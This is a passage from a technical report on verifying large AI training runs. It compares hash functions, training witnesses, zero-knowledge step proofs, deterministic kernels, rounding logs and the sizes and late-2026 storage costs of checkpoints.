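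Poseidon is a hash function designed for *zero-knowledge proofs*, in which the trainer proves that a computation on secret data gave the claimed result without revealing the data. The proof software translates every operation into equations called constraints, and proving takes longer when there are more of them. SHA-256 shuffles individual bits, which is awkward to express as equations, and needs about 7,500 constraints per block according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. Poseidon uses multiplication modulo a prime and needs about 75. On ordinary hardware SHA-256 is faster, because processors have fast instructions for shuffling bits and none for this kind of multiplication.

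The first row of the table uses Gan and Ghodsi's measurement and assumes four bytes per parameter. The other rows use figures from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, several of which are projections.

| Device and hash function | Throughput | Time for one 686 MB shard (arithmetic) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, sequential hashing of one file, slowest function tested | 0.25 GB/s (arithmetic) | 2.8 s | measured |
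| One 3 GHz CPU core with SHA-256 instructions | 1.6 GB/s (arithmetic) | 0.4 s | from a published cycle count |
| BlueField-3 network card, SHA-256 | about 10 GB/s | 0.07 s | software on the card's 16 cores |
| OCTEON 10 network processor, SHA-256 | 12–25 GB/s | 0.03–0.06 s | hardware on sale |
| BlueField-4 network card, SHA-256 | about 40 GB/s | 0.02 s | projected |
| H100 GPU, hashing alongside training | 80–120 GB/s | 0.006–0.009 s | estimate, not yet validated |
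| Programmable chip (FPGA), SHA-256 | over 100 GB/s | under 0.007 s | design target |
| FPGA or network card, Poseidon | below 1 GB/s | over 0.7 s | upper limit |

Hashing the state requires a throughput of only 40 MB per second per chip, so even the slow options are fast enough. If a GPU stopped training for 9 milliseconds in each step to hash its shard, the run would lose 0.05% of its time, which would cost about $100,000 (arithmetic). The choice of hash function can therefore depend on how the verifier will check the record. SHA-256 or BLAKE3 suits a verifier who re-runs steps, and Poseidon suits one who wants zero-knowledge proofs.

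### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma built a working system around a per-step chain. A recording program runs next to the training code on the trainer's own machines and handles each step as follows:

1. Before the update, it records a sketch of the weights, a hash of the optimizer values and a digest of the batch.
2. After the update, it records the new sketch and the new optimizer hash.
3. It hashes these entries together with the previous record and a number unique to the run, and uses the result as a random draw that selects 1% of steps.
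4. If the draw selects the step, the program immediately re-runs the update and compares the outcome with its record. It also logs one randomly chosen weight from both versions.
5. It signs the record with a key that it uses only once, and derives the next key from the current one.

As in *SciCheck*, a step is drawn for checking only after it has run. Re-running it immediately avoids storing a checkpoint, because its inputs are still available. In the reference run, the program would repeat 5,000 steps, which would cost about $2 million (arithmetic).

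The sketch multiplies each weight matrix W by a fixed matrix Q that has far fewer columns, all of length one and at right angles to each other, and the program hashes the product WQ. A trainer who secretly adds a change D to the weights goes undetected only if DQ = 0. Liu and Sharma prove that if Q has l columns, such a D must change at least l + 1 weights in every row it changes. Changing l or fewer weights in a row therefore always alters the sketch, and changing many makes it more likely that the one weight logged in a re-run step is among them.

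For large models this second check is weak. The paper's bound on the chance of missing such a change in one step is roughly

1 − p · G/N

where p is the share of steps re-run, G is the smallest number of weights the trainer must change to fool the sketch, and N is the number of weights in the model. With 2 trillion weights and a change to a few thousand of them, the bound is practically 1, which means no guarantee at all. It applies to a trainer who edits weights directly and leaves the optimizer values as they should be. Training on undeclared data normally changes the optimizer values too, and the program compares those in full whenever it re-runs a step.

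The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. On a model with 100 million parameters, Liu and Sharma searched for weight changes that would alter the model's behaviour on chosen text without changing the sketch. They even restricted the search to changes that the sketch should miss in exact arithmetic. Rounding errors still made these changes detectable, and the sketch detected every attempt they report.

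The program uses a different hash for the optimizer values. It scrambles each value, multiplies it by a random odd number and adds up the results modulo 2³². One round of this misses a difference with probability at most one half, so T rounds miss it with probability at most 2⁻ᵀ. The hash can show that a step started with the optimizer values the previous step produced. But the program draws new random numbers for each boundary between steps and then discards them, so a verifier can't recompute the hash later from a stored checkpoint.

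With the system running, training a 2.02-billion-parameter model split across two H100-class GPUs took at most 1.19 times the normal time and 1.11 times the normal memory. In a test on a single fully loaded GPU, the share of the chip's peak speed that went into training fell by less than 3%. On the reference run, a 19% slowdown would cost about $38 million and a 3% slowdown about $6 million (arithmetic). The 19% slowdown is close to the 20% overhead that Shavit expects trainers to resist.

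Neither figure applies directly to a large cluster. At 12 bytes per parameter, each of the two GPUs held about 12 GB of state. If a step takes 0.3 seconds, that works out to 40 GB per second per chip, a thousand times the load in the reference run. The overhead came mostly from copying optimizer values out of GPU memory and writing the records, so it should shrink when steps are longer and shards are smaller. But a test on two chips can't measure the delays that arise when 35,000 chips wait for the slowest one.

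The system's main weakness is that the recording program, which holds the signing keys, runs on machines the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma protect the program by obfuscation, which scrambles it so that the trainer can't easily extract the keys or alter what it does. They call this an engineering assumption. A stricter version would use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the program ran correctly, but it would be much slower. To test the obfuscation, they gave an AI coding agent eight hours to produce a false record, and it failed. They did not commission a full security audit. This protection may be enough for a leaderboard of research models, but a government checking a rival's compliance with a treaty would have to assume an opponent with far more skill and time.

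### Hashing values inside a step

A digest of the training state covers only the end of a step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose hashing values from within the step as well, so that a verifier can check a single operation. They select six *tensors*, or arrays of numbers, in each layer of the model. These are the layer's input and output, the queries, keys and values that feed its attention mechanism (the part that lets each token draw on others), and the output of that mechanism. While training continues, the GPU hashes all six with Poseidon and adds the roots to a chain. A check then goes like this:

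1. The verifier signs the end of the chain, which freezes it, and reveals a random seed that it committed to before training.
2. The seed determines which step, which layers and which entries of the tensors the trainer has to prove.
3. The trainer loads the weights for that step, repeats the relevant computation, and looks up the chosen entries.
4. Proof software checks that the entries belong to the published roots and that the declared operation produces them. For a matrix product, it recomputes each chosen entry from one row and one column.

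The verifier sees only the proof, which is about 200 kB, and doesn't learn the weights or the architecture. The output root of one layer must equal the input root of the next, so a trainer who falsifies a value in one layer has to carry it through the others. Separate records of network traffic guard against a trainer who invents a consistent set of roots for a run that never happened.

The paper estimates that, for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, proving a single operation would cost about $12. Proving a full step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000. To respond quickly when challenged for such a proof, the trainer would keep the weights from the latest 100 steps, which take up 81 TB for a model of this size.

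The training overhead is harder to determine. According to the paper, just reading the six tensors from memory takes 0.2% of training time. Its current hashing routine adds 1.6 to 3.3%, and its authors hope that an optimised one would add 0.5 to 1.5%. They call the latter range an estimate and say that the hashing overhead still needs to be tested on H100s with realistic workloads. The paper fully describes its measurements only for deterministic training.

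These tensors are far larger than the training state. Suppose the model in the reference run has 100 layers and a width of 16,384, meaning that it represents each token by 16,384 numbers in every layer. At two bytes per number, the tensors for one step take up

100 layers × 6 tensors × 16,384 numbers × 2 bytes × 100 million tokens ≈ 2 PB (arithmetic),

which is about 80 times the training state. Many models use narrower keys and values, which would lower the total to about 1.4 PB (arithmetic). Keeping the full set for every step would take about a billion terabytes. Their roots come to only 19 kB per step, or 9.6 GB for the run (arithmetic).

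Hashing 2 PB is still feasible. Each chip has to process about 56 GB per step, or 3.3 GB per second. At the estimated hashing speed of 80 to 120 GB per second, this takes 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, or 3 to 4% of the step if it can't overlap with training (arithmetic). The speed of the hash function matters here, unlike with the training state. The paper mentions moving the hashing to network cards or CPUs, but by its figures Poseidon runs below 1 GB per second on a network card, so this would probably require SHA-256 and proofs that take much more compute.

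The design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model like the one in the reference run, the trainer would also have to commit to each token's route through the model at every step, and the proof would have to check how that route was computed. The paper also leaves reinforcement learning for later work. Even for dense models, nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient computation for a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. The paper calls this the riskiest part of its plan, which it estimates will take about three years.

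### When a digest can't be checked

Like any commitment, the chain is useful as evidence only if someone can produce or recompute the data behind it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that freezing the chain does not show that the trainer still has those data. A trainer at level 2 has stored no intermediate states, so any check must start from the initial weights or from a surviving checkpoint.

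Digests are very useful when a verifier can recompute the states. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a procedure for settling disputes between a trainer and an auditor who has repeated the run. The two compare digests from the middle of the run. If the digests match, the disagreement began later, and otherwise it began earlier. By halving the range each time, they can find the first differing step out of 500,000 in 19 comparisons (log₂ 500,000 ≈ 18.9). A judge then needs to repeat only that step.

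Comparing hashes works only if an honest repetition gives exactly the same bits, which rounding can prevent. In one of Srivastava and colleagues' examples, adding 10.02, about 13.16 and 0.2 in two orders gives results that still differ after rounding to 16 bits. Different types of GPU split up long sums differently because they vary in number of processing units and cache size. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results when they repeated a run on the same type of GPU, but a different trained model when they switched types, even with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. A verifier could instead compare the weights within a small tolerance, but this requires stored weights, and the digests of the steps between them would be useless.

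Hardware faults can also cause mismatches. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one silent error, a wrong result that triggers no alarm, per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the reference run would have 840 to 8,400 silent errors, or 8 to 84 per day, which covers 5,000 steps. If such an error changes the training state, an honest trainer's digests will not match a correct replay from that step onwards. The replay can continue only if the trainer has stored the state after the error or can reproduce the error exactly. A dishonest trainer could also blame a deliberate change on a hardware fault, and the paper lists telling the two apart as an open problem.

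### Deterministic kernels

A *kernel* is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU. Deterministic kernels always add numbers in the same order, so repeating a step on the same type of chip gives the same bits. They slow training but add almost nothing to the transcript, since the trainer only has to record the software versions, the settings and the order of the sums.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown from deterministic mode on a model with 7 billion parameters and eight H100s. It was 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Most of it came from computing the attention gradient, which took 23 to 82% longer. The reference run uses sequences of 8,192 tokens, so a slowdown of 8.2% would cost about $16 million, over a hundred times as much as hashing the state (arithmetic).

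The test split the model's state across the chips but let each chip compute whole layers. Very large models often also split individual layers across the chips in a server, which requires summing partial results many times per step. In the paper's tests, the standard routine for these sums was not repeatable for data larger than 128 MB, and the repeatable alternatives lost 64% or 89% of the bandwidth. The effect on total training time may be small if the chips can compute while they exchange data, but the paper does not test this on a full run. It proposes writing a repeatable routine for the fixed layout of one server.

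Some developers, like DeepSeek, may accept part of this overhead anyway, because repeatable runs are easier to debug. The verifier still needs the same type of chip as the trainer, which may be hard to get years later or where export controls apply.

### Rounding logs

Srivastava and colleagues developed a method for a verifier whose chips differ from the trainer's. The trainer computes each layer in higher precision than the model needs, for instance with 64-bit numbers, and then rounds the output to 32 bits. Differences between chips first appear in the lowest bits, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding can fail to remove them when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because one chip may round up and the other down.

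To prevent this, the trainer logs one of three codes for every value: rounded down, rounded up, or ignore. The trainer uses "ignore" when the value is far enough from the halfway point that both chips will round it the same way. The auditor repeats the training and follows the logged direction wherever its own rounding would differ. In tests, this gave exactly the same weights on three types of Nvidia GPU for entire training runs.

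Five of these codes fit into one byte, since there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The log sizes for one training step are:

| Model | One byte per code | Packed | Packed and compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters | 456 MB | 105 MB | 91–96 MB |
| GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters | 92 MB | 22 MB | 18–20 MB |

An older scheme that stores the weights needs 2.78 GB by the paper's count, over 140 times as much as the GPT-2 log. The log's size advantage disappears at the scale of the reference run, because the log grows with the number of tokens in a batch while the weights stay the same size, and the GPT-2 test used batches of only 512 tokens. Scaled up by tokens, layers and width, the log for one step of the reference run would be around 700 TB, almost 30 times the size of the training state (arithmetic).

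Nearly all of these codes are unnecessary, because the auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step in the tests. If the trainer could predict which ones, a list of their positions would take about 200 bytes (arithmetic), but no method for predicting them exists yet. The trainer could also save storage by writing the log only for the steps that a verifier decides to check. It would repeat those steps on its own type of chip, with deterministic settings, to produce the log. The repeated steps would have to end in the same state as the original ones, which the verifier could check against the digests published during training, so the trainer could not choose convenient rounding directions afterwards.

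Without such digests, a trainer who knows the auditor's type of GPU could try rounding each borderline value both up and down and keep the model they prefer. Srivastava and colleagues consider the risk small, because every choice still follows the agreed data and settings, and the resulting models differ less than models trained on the same data in a different order.

Writing the log on demand saves storage but not computing time, because the trainer has to use the higher precision and the extra rounding from the start. In the tests, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The software was an unoptimised prototype that wrote its logs to disk during training, and it does not yet support training on many chips at once. At the same slowdown, the reference run would cost an extra $40 to $80 million (arithmetic). Unless that extra cost falls a great deal, the trainer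 would spend less by using deterministic kernels and setting aside some of its own chips for the verifier.

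## Storing checkpoints: how large, how often, at what price

A digest can't restore a training state, so at logging level 3 and above the trainer also keeps checkpoints from which a verifier can replay parts of the run. The cost depends on how many bytes each parameter takes, how many checkpoints the trainer keeps, and the price of storage. By one index, hard disks cost two and a half times as much in August 2026 as a year earlier.

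### From parameters to terabytes

Chips do most training arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. A copy of the weights in this format takes 2 bytes per parameter, or 4 TB for the reference run (arithmetic). That is enough to use the model, but a single training step often changes a weight by less than a 16-bit number can express, so training software also keeps a 32-bit copy, the *master weights*. The master weights and Adam's two running averages together take 12 bytes per parameter, or 24 TB, which is the size used for the hashing figures above. *OOM* (2026), which describes a way to train mixture-of-experts models with less GPU memory, uses the same 12-byte count.

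The checkpoint can omit the gradient, because the next step computes a new one. It can also omit the 16-bit weights, because the software can recreate them by rounding the master weights.

Real checkpoints are close to this size. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on 60 servers. Each checkpoint was about 1.3 TB, which works out to 12.7 bytes per parameter. *BitSnap* (2025) gives 2.3 TB for GPT-3, which works out to about 13 bytes for each of its 175 billion parameters.

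A checkpoint also contains smaller items. ByteDance's checkpointing system, described in *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), saves the step number, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the state of the data loader. The data loader collects text samples until they fill a sequence, so at any moment it holds some text that the model hasn't seen yet. Without that text, a replay would pack the next sequences differently and depart from the original run.

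Some developers train with less precise optimizer values. NVIDIA's training library Megatron Core can store each of Adam's two values in 16 bits or even 8, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). *M+Adam* (2026) lists a variant that also stores the master weights in only 16 bits. To keep small updates from being lost, this variant rounds each new weight up or down at random, so that the errors cancel on average. A verifier needs the same random numbers to repeat the rounding, which is another reason to save the state of the random number generator.

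Muon also saves space because it stores only one value per parameter. Developers use it for the large weight matrices and usually keep Adam for the other parameters, which adds little storage. For a model with 6.78 billion parameters in *Where Should Optimizer State Live?* (2026), Muon's values took up about 25 GB and Adam's took up 0.8 GB.

| What the checkpoint holds | Bytes per parameter | Size for the reference run (arithmetic) |
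|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights only | 2 | 4 TB |
| 16-bit master weights, two 16-bit Adam values | 6 | 12 TB |
| 32-bit master weights, two 8-bit Adam values | 6 | 12 TB |
| 32-bit master weights, two 16-bit Adam values | 8 | 16 TB |
| 32-bit master weights, one 32-bit Muon value | slightly over 8 | about 16 TB |
| 32-bit master weights, two 32-bit Adam values | 12 | 24 TB |

Several of the largest open models use Muon or a variant of it. *Kimi K2* (2025) trained a model with 1 trillion parameters this way. With 32-bit values, its full checkpoint would be about 8 TB, compared with 12 TB under Adam, and that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be about 13 TB, compared with 19 TB (arithmetic). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reduced the use of Adam further. Its model has an extra set of embedding tables, for which Adam would have needed much more memory, so it switched these tables to an update rule that,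 like Muon, keeps one value per parameter.

Developers make these choices to save GPU memory, and smaller checkpoints are a side effect. A trainer can't get the same saving by training with 32-bit values and rounding them when writing the checkpoint, because the stored state would differ from the one the run continued from and wouldn't match the published digest. The figures below use the full 24 TB, so a trainer using Muon can reduce them by about a third.

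### Volume at each spacing

The table shows how much the trainer has to store at different checkpoint spacings. All its figures are calculated. The disk prices are based on *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which puts a 28 TB hard disk at about 500 euros in early 2026, or 18 euros per terabyte.

| Spacing | Logging level | Time between checkpoints | Checkpoints kept | Volume | Average write rate | Bare disks, early 2026 |
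|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 steps | 3 | 1 day | 100 | 2.4 PB | 0.28 GB/s | €43,000 |
| 1,000 steps | 4 | 4.8 hours | 500 | 12 PB | 1.4 GB/s | €214,000 |
| 100 steps | 4 | 29 minutes | 5,000 | 120 PB | 14 GB/s | €2.1 million |
| 1 step | 5 | 17 seconds | 500,000 | 12 EB | 1.4 TB/s | €214 million |

Costs at logging level 4 vary widely, because saving a checkpoint every 100 steps takes ten times as much storage as saving one every 1,000. At level 5, the disks alone would cost about as much as the training run.

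The write rates are averages over the whole run, but a trainer writes checkpoints in bursts. The storage system in *From Detection to Recovery* can write at most 250 GB per second and averaged 40 GB per second during saves. At these speeds, a 24 TB checkpoint would take between 1.6 and 10 minutes to write (arithmetic), which is fast enough to save every 100 steps. Saving every step would require writing at more than five times that system's maximum speed, continuously for 100 days (arithmetic).

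Buying faster storage doesn't guarantee faster saves. On the Solar Open cluster, write requests spent 93% of their time waiting in a queue, because dozens of servers sent data at once. The engineers' tests with two to four servers did not reveal the bottleneck that appeared with 60. The reference run would have more than 4,000 servers with eight chips each (arithmetic).

### Storage prices in late 2026

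The price of 500 euros was already low when Cankaya and colleagues used it. Club386's *HDD prices climb 46% in just four months* lists an 18 TB Toshiba disk at 419 euros in January 2026, up from 288 euros four months earlier. By September the same model cost 858 euros, or about 48 euros per terabyte, according to 24 Канал's *Цены на накопители будут расти еще год*. That article cites the German site ComputerBase, which found that hard disk prices had risen by 134% on average within a year and solid-state drive prices by 129%.

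Prices for data-centre drives show a similar rise for disks and a steeper one for flash, the memory used in solid-state drives. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* reports that in August 2026 a 30 TB disk cost $1,216, up from $495 in the third quarter of 2025. A 30 TB flash drive cost $22,600, up from $3,460 a year earlier. The figures come from VDURA, which sells storage systems combining disks and flash, so it benefits when flash alone looks expensive. Prices also vary by seller and date. In late April, ListOfDisks' *Weekly Storage Price Briefing* (2026) gave a median of $21.43 per terabyte for 28 TB disks, about half VDURA's August price per terabyte.

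Besides the drives, a trainer needs servers to hold them, network equipment, spare drives and at least one more copy of the data. VDURA prices a complete 25 PB system at $12.86 million with a mix of disks and flash and at $51.6 million with flash only. This works out to $514 and $2,064 per terabyte, compared with $41 for a bare disk. An archive of old checkpoints doesn't have to feed data to thousands of chips quickly, as these systems do, so its price should fall somewhere between that of bare disks and that of a complete system. The third column of the next table assumes that servers and other equipment double the price of the disks and that the trainer keeps two copies, for a total of four times the bare price. All figures in the table are calculated from VDURA's August prices.

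| Spacing | Bare disks, one copy | Two copies on disk, with servers | Mixed disk and flash system | Bare flash, one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 steps | $97,000 | $390,000 | $1.2 million | $1.8 million |
| 1,000 steps | $490,000 | $1.9 million | $6.2 million | $9 million |
| 100 steps | $4.9 million | $19 million | $62 million | $90 million |
| 1 step | $490 million | $1.9 billion | $6.2 billion | $9 billion |

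On the middle assumption, daily checkpoints cost 0.2% of the reference run's $200 million. Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps costs 1%, and saving one every 100 steps costs 10% (arithmetic). For a model as sparse as DeepSeek's, the share would be about six times as high, or 6% for a checkpoint every 1,000 steps (arithmetic). Only the wider spacings stay near 1%, which Shavit gives as an example of an overhead that trainers would accept fairly easily.

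Storing the checkpoints adds little to the run's electricity use. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, one copy of all the checkpoints fills 4,000 disks of 30 TB. If each disk draws 10 watts, the disks use 40 kW, while the 35,000 chips draw about 25 MW at 700 watts each (arithmetic).

Tape and cloud archives suit checkpoints in principle, because the trainer writes them once and will probably never read most of them again. A tape on a shelf uses no electricity, but someone has to load it before a verifier can use the data. A cloud archive charges by the month, so its cost depends on how long the agreement requires the trainer to keep the data. For 12 PB, each dollar per terabyte per month adds $144,000 a year (arithmetic). At $1 per terabyte per month, the fees would exceed the August price of bare disks after about three and a half years, although they would also cover servers and staff (arithmetic).

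A trainer may now have more trouble getting disks than paying for them. Seagate and Western Digital have told investors they have sold all the data-centre disks they will make through 2027, and Tom's Hardware notes that buyers without a long-term contract pay more than VDURA's listed price. 24 Канал reports that most of Seagate's capacity is already allocated until 2028 and expects no clear fall in disk prices before then. Toshiba plans to double its capacity for data-centre disks by fiscal 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *WDC, STX Stocks Slide Up To 10%*. But Seagate's chief financial officer says the gap between supply and demand is growing, according to MarketBeat's *Seagate Technology Sees Widening Storage Gap, Plans Bigger Buybacks*.

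Even so, most logging levels would need only a small share of the disks the industry ships. Seagate alone shipped 695 EB of data-centre storage in fiscal 2026. Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps would use less than 0.02% of that, and level 5 would use about 1.7% (arithmetic). Large developers also buy disks for many other purposes. Seagate's finance chief says that disks make up a low- to mid-single-digit percentage of its customers' capital spending, and that higher prices therefore affect them relatively little.

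### What developers already write

Trainers of large models save checkpoints anyway, because hardware fails. During 54 days of training Llama 3 405B in 2024, on up to 16,384 H100s, Meta's run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. After each stop, the trainer reloads the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. *BitSnap* gives a few hundred steps as the typical interval between checkpoints.

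Saving used to interrupt training for a long time. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance once needed 200 seconds on average to save a model with 175 billion parameters from 4,096 GPUs. *Asynchronous* saving hides most of this delay. The GPUs quickly copy their state into the ordinary memory of their servers, then resume training while another process writes the copy to storage. With this and other changes, ByteDance's system cut the time lost to saving by a factor of 54 on average compared with open-source tools. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) reports a system that is 2 to 10 times faster than two older tools, DeepSpeed and TorchSnapshot, measured as the size of a checkpoint divided by the time training has to wait for it.

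In the reference run, each chip holds a 686 MB shard. Copying the shard to server memory at 20 GB per second would pause training for 0.03 seconds (arithmetic). Pausing at every step would take only 0.2% of the run's time, which would cost about $400,000 (arithmetic). The main obstacle to level 5 is therefore the volume of data.

Saving checkpoints can slow training more in experiments with small models. *LayerCheck* (2026) describes a system that saves at every step but skips layers that have changed little. Training still took 11.7 to 20.0% longer on three small models, one of them with 1 billion parameters. Small models have short steps, so each save has less time to finish in the background than it would in a 17-second step.

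*From Detection to Recovery* gives a detailed picture of normal practice. Over 55 days, the Solar Open cluster wrote 523 checkpoints. During the main phase of training, it saved about every 2.2 hours. The analysts estimate that each save lasted 18 seconds, which comes to 0.22% of training time. Failures were more expensive, because each one destroyed about an hour of work on average, and together the two kinds of loss took 2.2% of training time. To find a better interval, the analysts used a standard formula:

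T = √(2 · δ · M)

Here δ is the time one save takes and M is the average time between failures. Saving more often adds time spent on saves but reduces the work repeated after a failure, and T is the interval that minimizes the total time lost. With δ = 18 seconds and M = 56.2 hours, T is about 45 minutes, a third of the interval the cluster used.

A larger cluster has to save more often, since it fails more often. Cankaya and colleagues derive a rate of about one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours from the Llama 3 run. At that rate, the reference run would fail every 1.4 hours. If each save again held up training for 18 seconds, the best interval would be about 7 minutes, or 25 steps (arithmetic). The trainer would write about 20,000 checkpoints during the run, totaling 480 PB (arithmetic). If the pause were shorter, the best interval would be shorter too.

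Recovery alone would therefore produce more checkpoints than level 4 requires. The trainer would keep one in four of them for a spacing of 100 steps, one in 40 for 1,000 steps, and one in 200 for daily checkpoints (arithmetic). For recovery, the trainer needs only the latest few and can overwrite the rest. The chips already pause for these saves and the storage system already handles the writing, so verification mainly adds the cost of storing checkpoints for longer.

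Some developers keep old checkpoints even without a verifier. The 523 Solar Open checkpoints had a calculated total size of about 680 TB, and the data on the cluster's storage grew by about 510 TB over the same period, mainly because checkpoints accumulated. The operators therefore seem to have kept most of them. Developers also use old checkpoints to test how a model is progressing and to start later training phases. The Solar Open cluster had room for 2.25 PB, so it could keep almost everything, but a trainer with 480 PB of checkpoints would have to choose which ones to keep.

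Checkpoint files often reflect how the trainer divided the model among its chips, so a verifier with fewer chips would have to rearrange them to load them. Over six months, ByteDance's engineers counted almost 35,000 rearrangements for a different number of chips, most of them for evaluation or later training phases (arithmetic). With their older scripts, resuming pre-training on a changed set of chips took an extra half hour on average. Wan and colleagues avoid this by storing each piece of a weight matrix with its position in the whole matrix, so that any number of chips can load the parts they need. A transcript should use such a format, but the checkpoint should also include the original division, because the format doesn't remove rounding differences.

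### Making checkpoints smaller without losing exactness

*Lossless compression*, which restores every bit, saves less on model weights than on text. A 32-bit number has one bit for its sign, 8 for its exponent (its order of magnitude) and 23 for its remaining digits. Weights in a matrix tend to have similar magnitudes, so the exponents compress well, but the remaining digits look random and hardly compress at all. If the weights follow a bell curve, the 8 exponent bits contain only about 2.5 bits of information. A 32-bit weight would then shrink by about 17%, and a 16-bit weight in the usual training format, which has far fewer random digits, by about 34% (arithmetic). If Adam's values compress as well as the weights, a full checkpoint would shrink from 24 TB to about 20 TB. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, this would save about $80,000 in bare disks (arithmetic). These are theoretical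 estimates, and actual savings will vary with the model and the software.

A trainer could also store the differences between neighbouring checkpoints. This works best when the checkpoints are one step apart, because the leading digits of most weights stay the same. It works much less well at wider spacings, especially for the optimizer values. With a common setting, each step keeps 90% of Adam's first average and takes the other 10% from the new gradient. After 100 steps, less than 0.003% of the old average remains (0.9^100), so storing the difference saves almost no space. The second average usually changes more slowly, but if each step keeps 95% of it, it too is almost entirely new after 100 steps.

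For level 5, storing gradients is a better option. Anyone who has the state before a step and the gradient averaged over the batch can compute the next state without processing the batch again, so the trainer could keep an occasional full checkpoint and only the gradient for each step in between. *DeepSeek-V4* describes sending many of the gradients between chips as 16-bit numbers but adding them up in 32 bits. At 32 bits, or 4 bytes, per parameter, each gradient of the reference run takes up 8 TB, and level 5 shrinks from 12 EB to about 4 EB (arithmetic). The bare disks would still cost $160 million at August prices. A stored gradient also doesn't show that it came from the declared batch, so the verifier still has to recompute the gradients of the steps it wants to check.

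Other methods save more space but don't restore the exact state. *BitSnap* stores numbers with fewer bits, which is called *quantization*, and leaves out some of the values. *LayerCheck* skips some layers when saving and keeps a slightly older copy of each. Such checkpoints work well for recovery, since a small error rarely harms the rest of the run. But their digests will not match the published ones, and a replay that starts from them will drift from the original. A trainer could solve this by loading the reduced checkpoint and continuing from it, which makes the rounded values part of the run. Each reload would disturb training slightly, however, so the trainer would probably do this only for the few checkpoints it intends to keep.

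### Keeping the weights without the optimizer values

Saving only the 16-bit weights cuts a checkpoint to one sixth of its full size. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, total storage falls from 120 PB to 20 PB (arithmetic). A verifier can use these weights to run and test the model at each checkpoint, compute its loss on declared and undeclared data, and recompute the gradient for the next batch.

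The verifier can't repeat the update from the 16-bit weights alone. Adam's next update depends on both running averages, and a verifier who starts them from zero gets a different result. The averages recover after some tens or hundreds of steps, but by then the weights have diverged from those of the original run. The 16-bit weights also lack the precision needed to accumulate small updates. The verifier could then only check whether the two runs' weights match within a tolerance, which a dishonest trainer could exploit.

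A mixed scheme keeps more of the evidence. The trainer could store the full state every 1,000 steps and 16-bit weights at every hundredth step in between. The full states would take 12 PB and the weights 18 PB, together a quarter of the volume of full checkpoints every 100 steps. The verifier starts a replay from a full state and compares its weights with the stored ones as it goes. If the replay is exact to the bit, digests serve the same purpose and take almost no storage, so the extra weights are worth storing only when the verifier's chips round differently from the trainer's. The stored weights then show whether the two runs drift apart slowly, as rounding would suggest, or separate suddenly at one point.

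### Rolling windows

A trainer can also keep the weights from every step for a short time, as in the zero-knowledge scheme of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. Its 81 TB window holds 100 sets of 16-bit weights for a model with 405 billion parameters, with each new set replacing the oldest. The paper puts the cost below 0.1% of a $100 million training run. The trainer doesn't need to store optimizer values, because a challenge concerns only the computation inside a step.

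The same window would take up 400 TB in the reference run (arithmetic). Bare flash drives for it would cost about $300,000 in August 2026, or 0.15% of the run's cost (arithmetic). The trainer would have to write 4 TB every 17 seconds, or 230 GB per second, which is close to the maximum speed of the Solar Open cluster's shared storage (arithmetic).

Drives inside the training servers could do this work instead. With eight chips per server, each server would write only 53 MB per second. Even a window of full training states would need 320 MB per second and 550 GB of space per server (arithmetic). *BitSnap* gives 3.5 GB per second as the top speed of a common type of flash drive, so one drive per server should be fast enough. But when a server fails, its part of the window is lost, so each server should also keep a copy of another server's data.

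The window of 100 steps covers only 29 minutes of the reference run (arithmetic). A verifier has to choose its steps within that time, which requires either a permanent connection or an automatic draw like the one in *SciCheck*. The trainer could then move the drawn states to disk before they expire. Storing 500 of them would take 12 PB, the same as storing one checkpoint every 1,000 steps (arithmetic).

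A window does not help with questions that come up later. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that sampling from the whole run requires either keeping all the weights or replaying the run deterministically from lasting checkpoints. To replay it, the trainer also has to keep the optimizer values, the states of the data loader and any random number generators, the numerical precision, and the order in which the chips added their results. The paper's storage cost estimate covers only the window.

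### Open projects as existing transcripts

Some open projects already publish something close to a transcript. For the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, anyone can download 154 checkpoints per model and reconstruct the exact order of the training data. The largest model has 12 billion parameters, so its 154 sets of 16-bit weights take up about 3.7 TB (arithmetic). Full training states would take up about 22 TB, less than a single checkpoint of the reference run (arithmetic). The open projects OLMo, Marin and Apertus also share much more of their training process than commercial developers do.

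Reports from open projects also describe the hardware and software used in a run, which a verifier needs to know to replay it exactly. *K2-V2* (2025), from the open project LLM360, describes how its developers divided the work among servers with eight H200 chips each, and how a program detects hardware faults, stops the job and restarts it automatically. Like rollbacks, these restarts belong in the transcript, because a replay without them may diverge from the original run.

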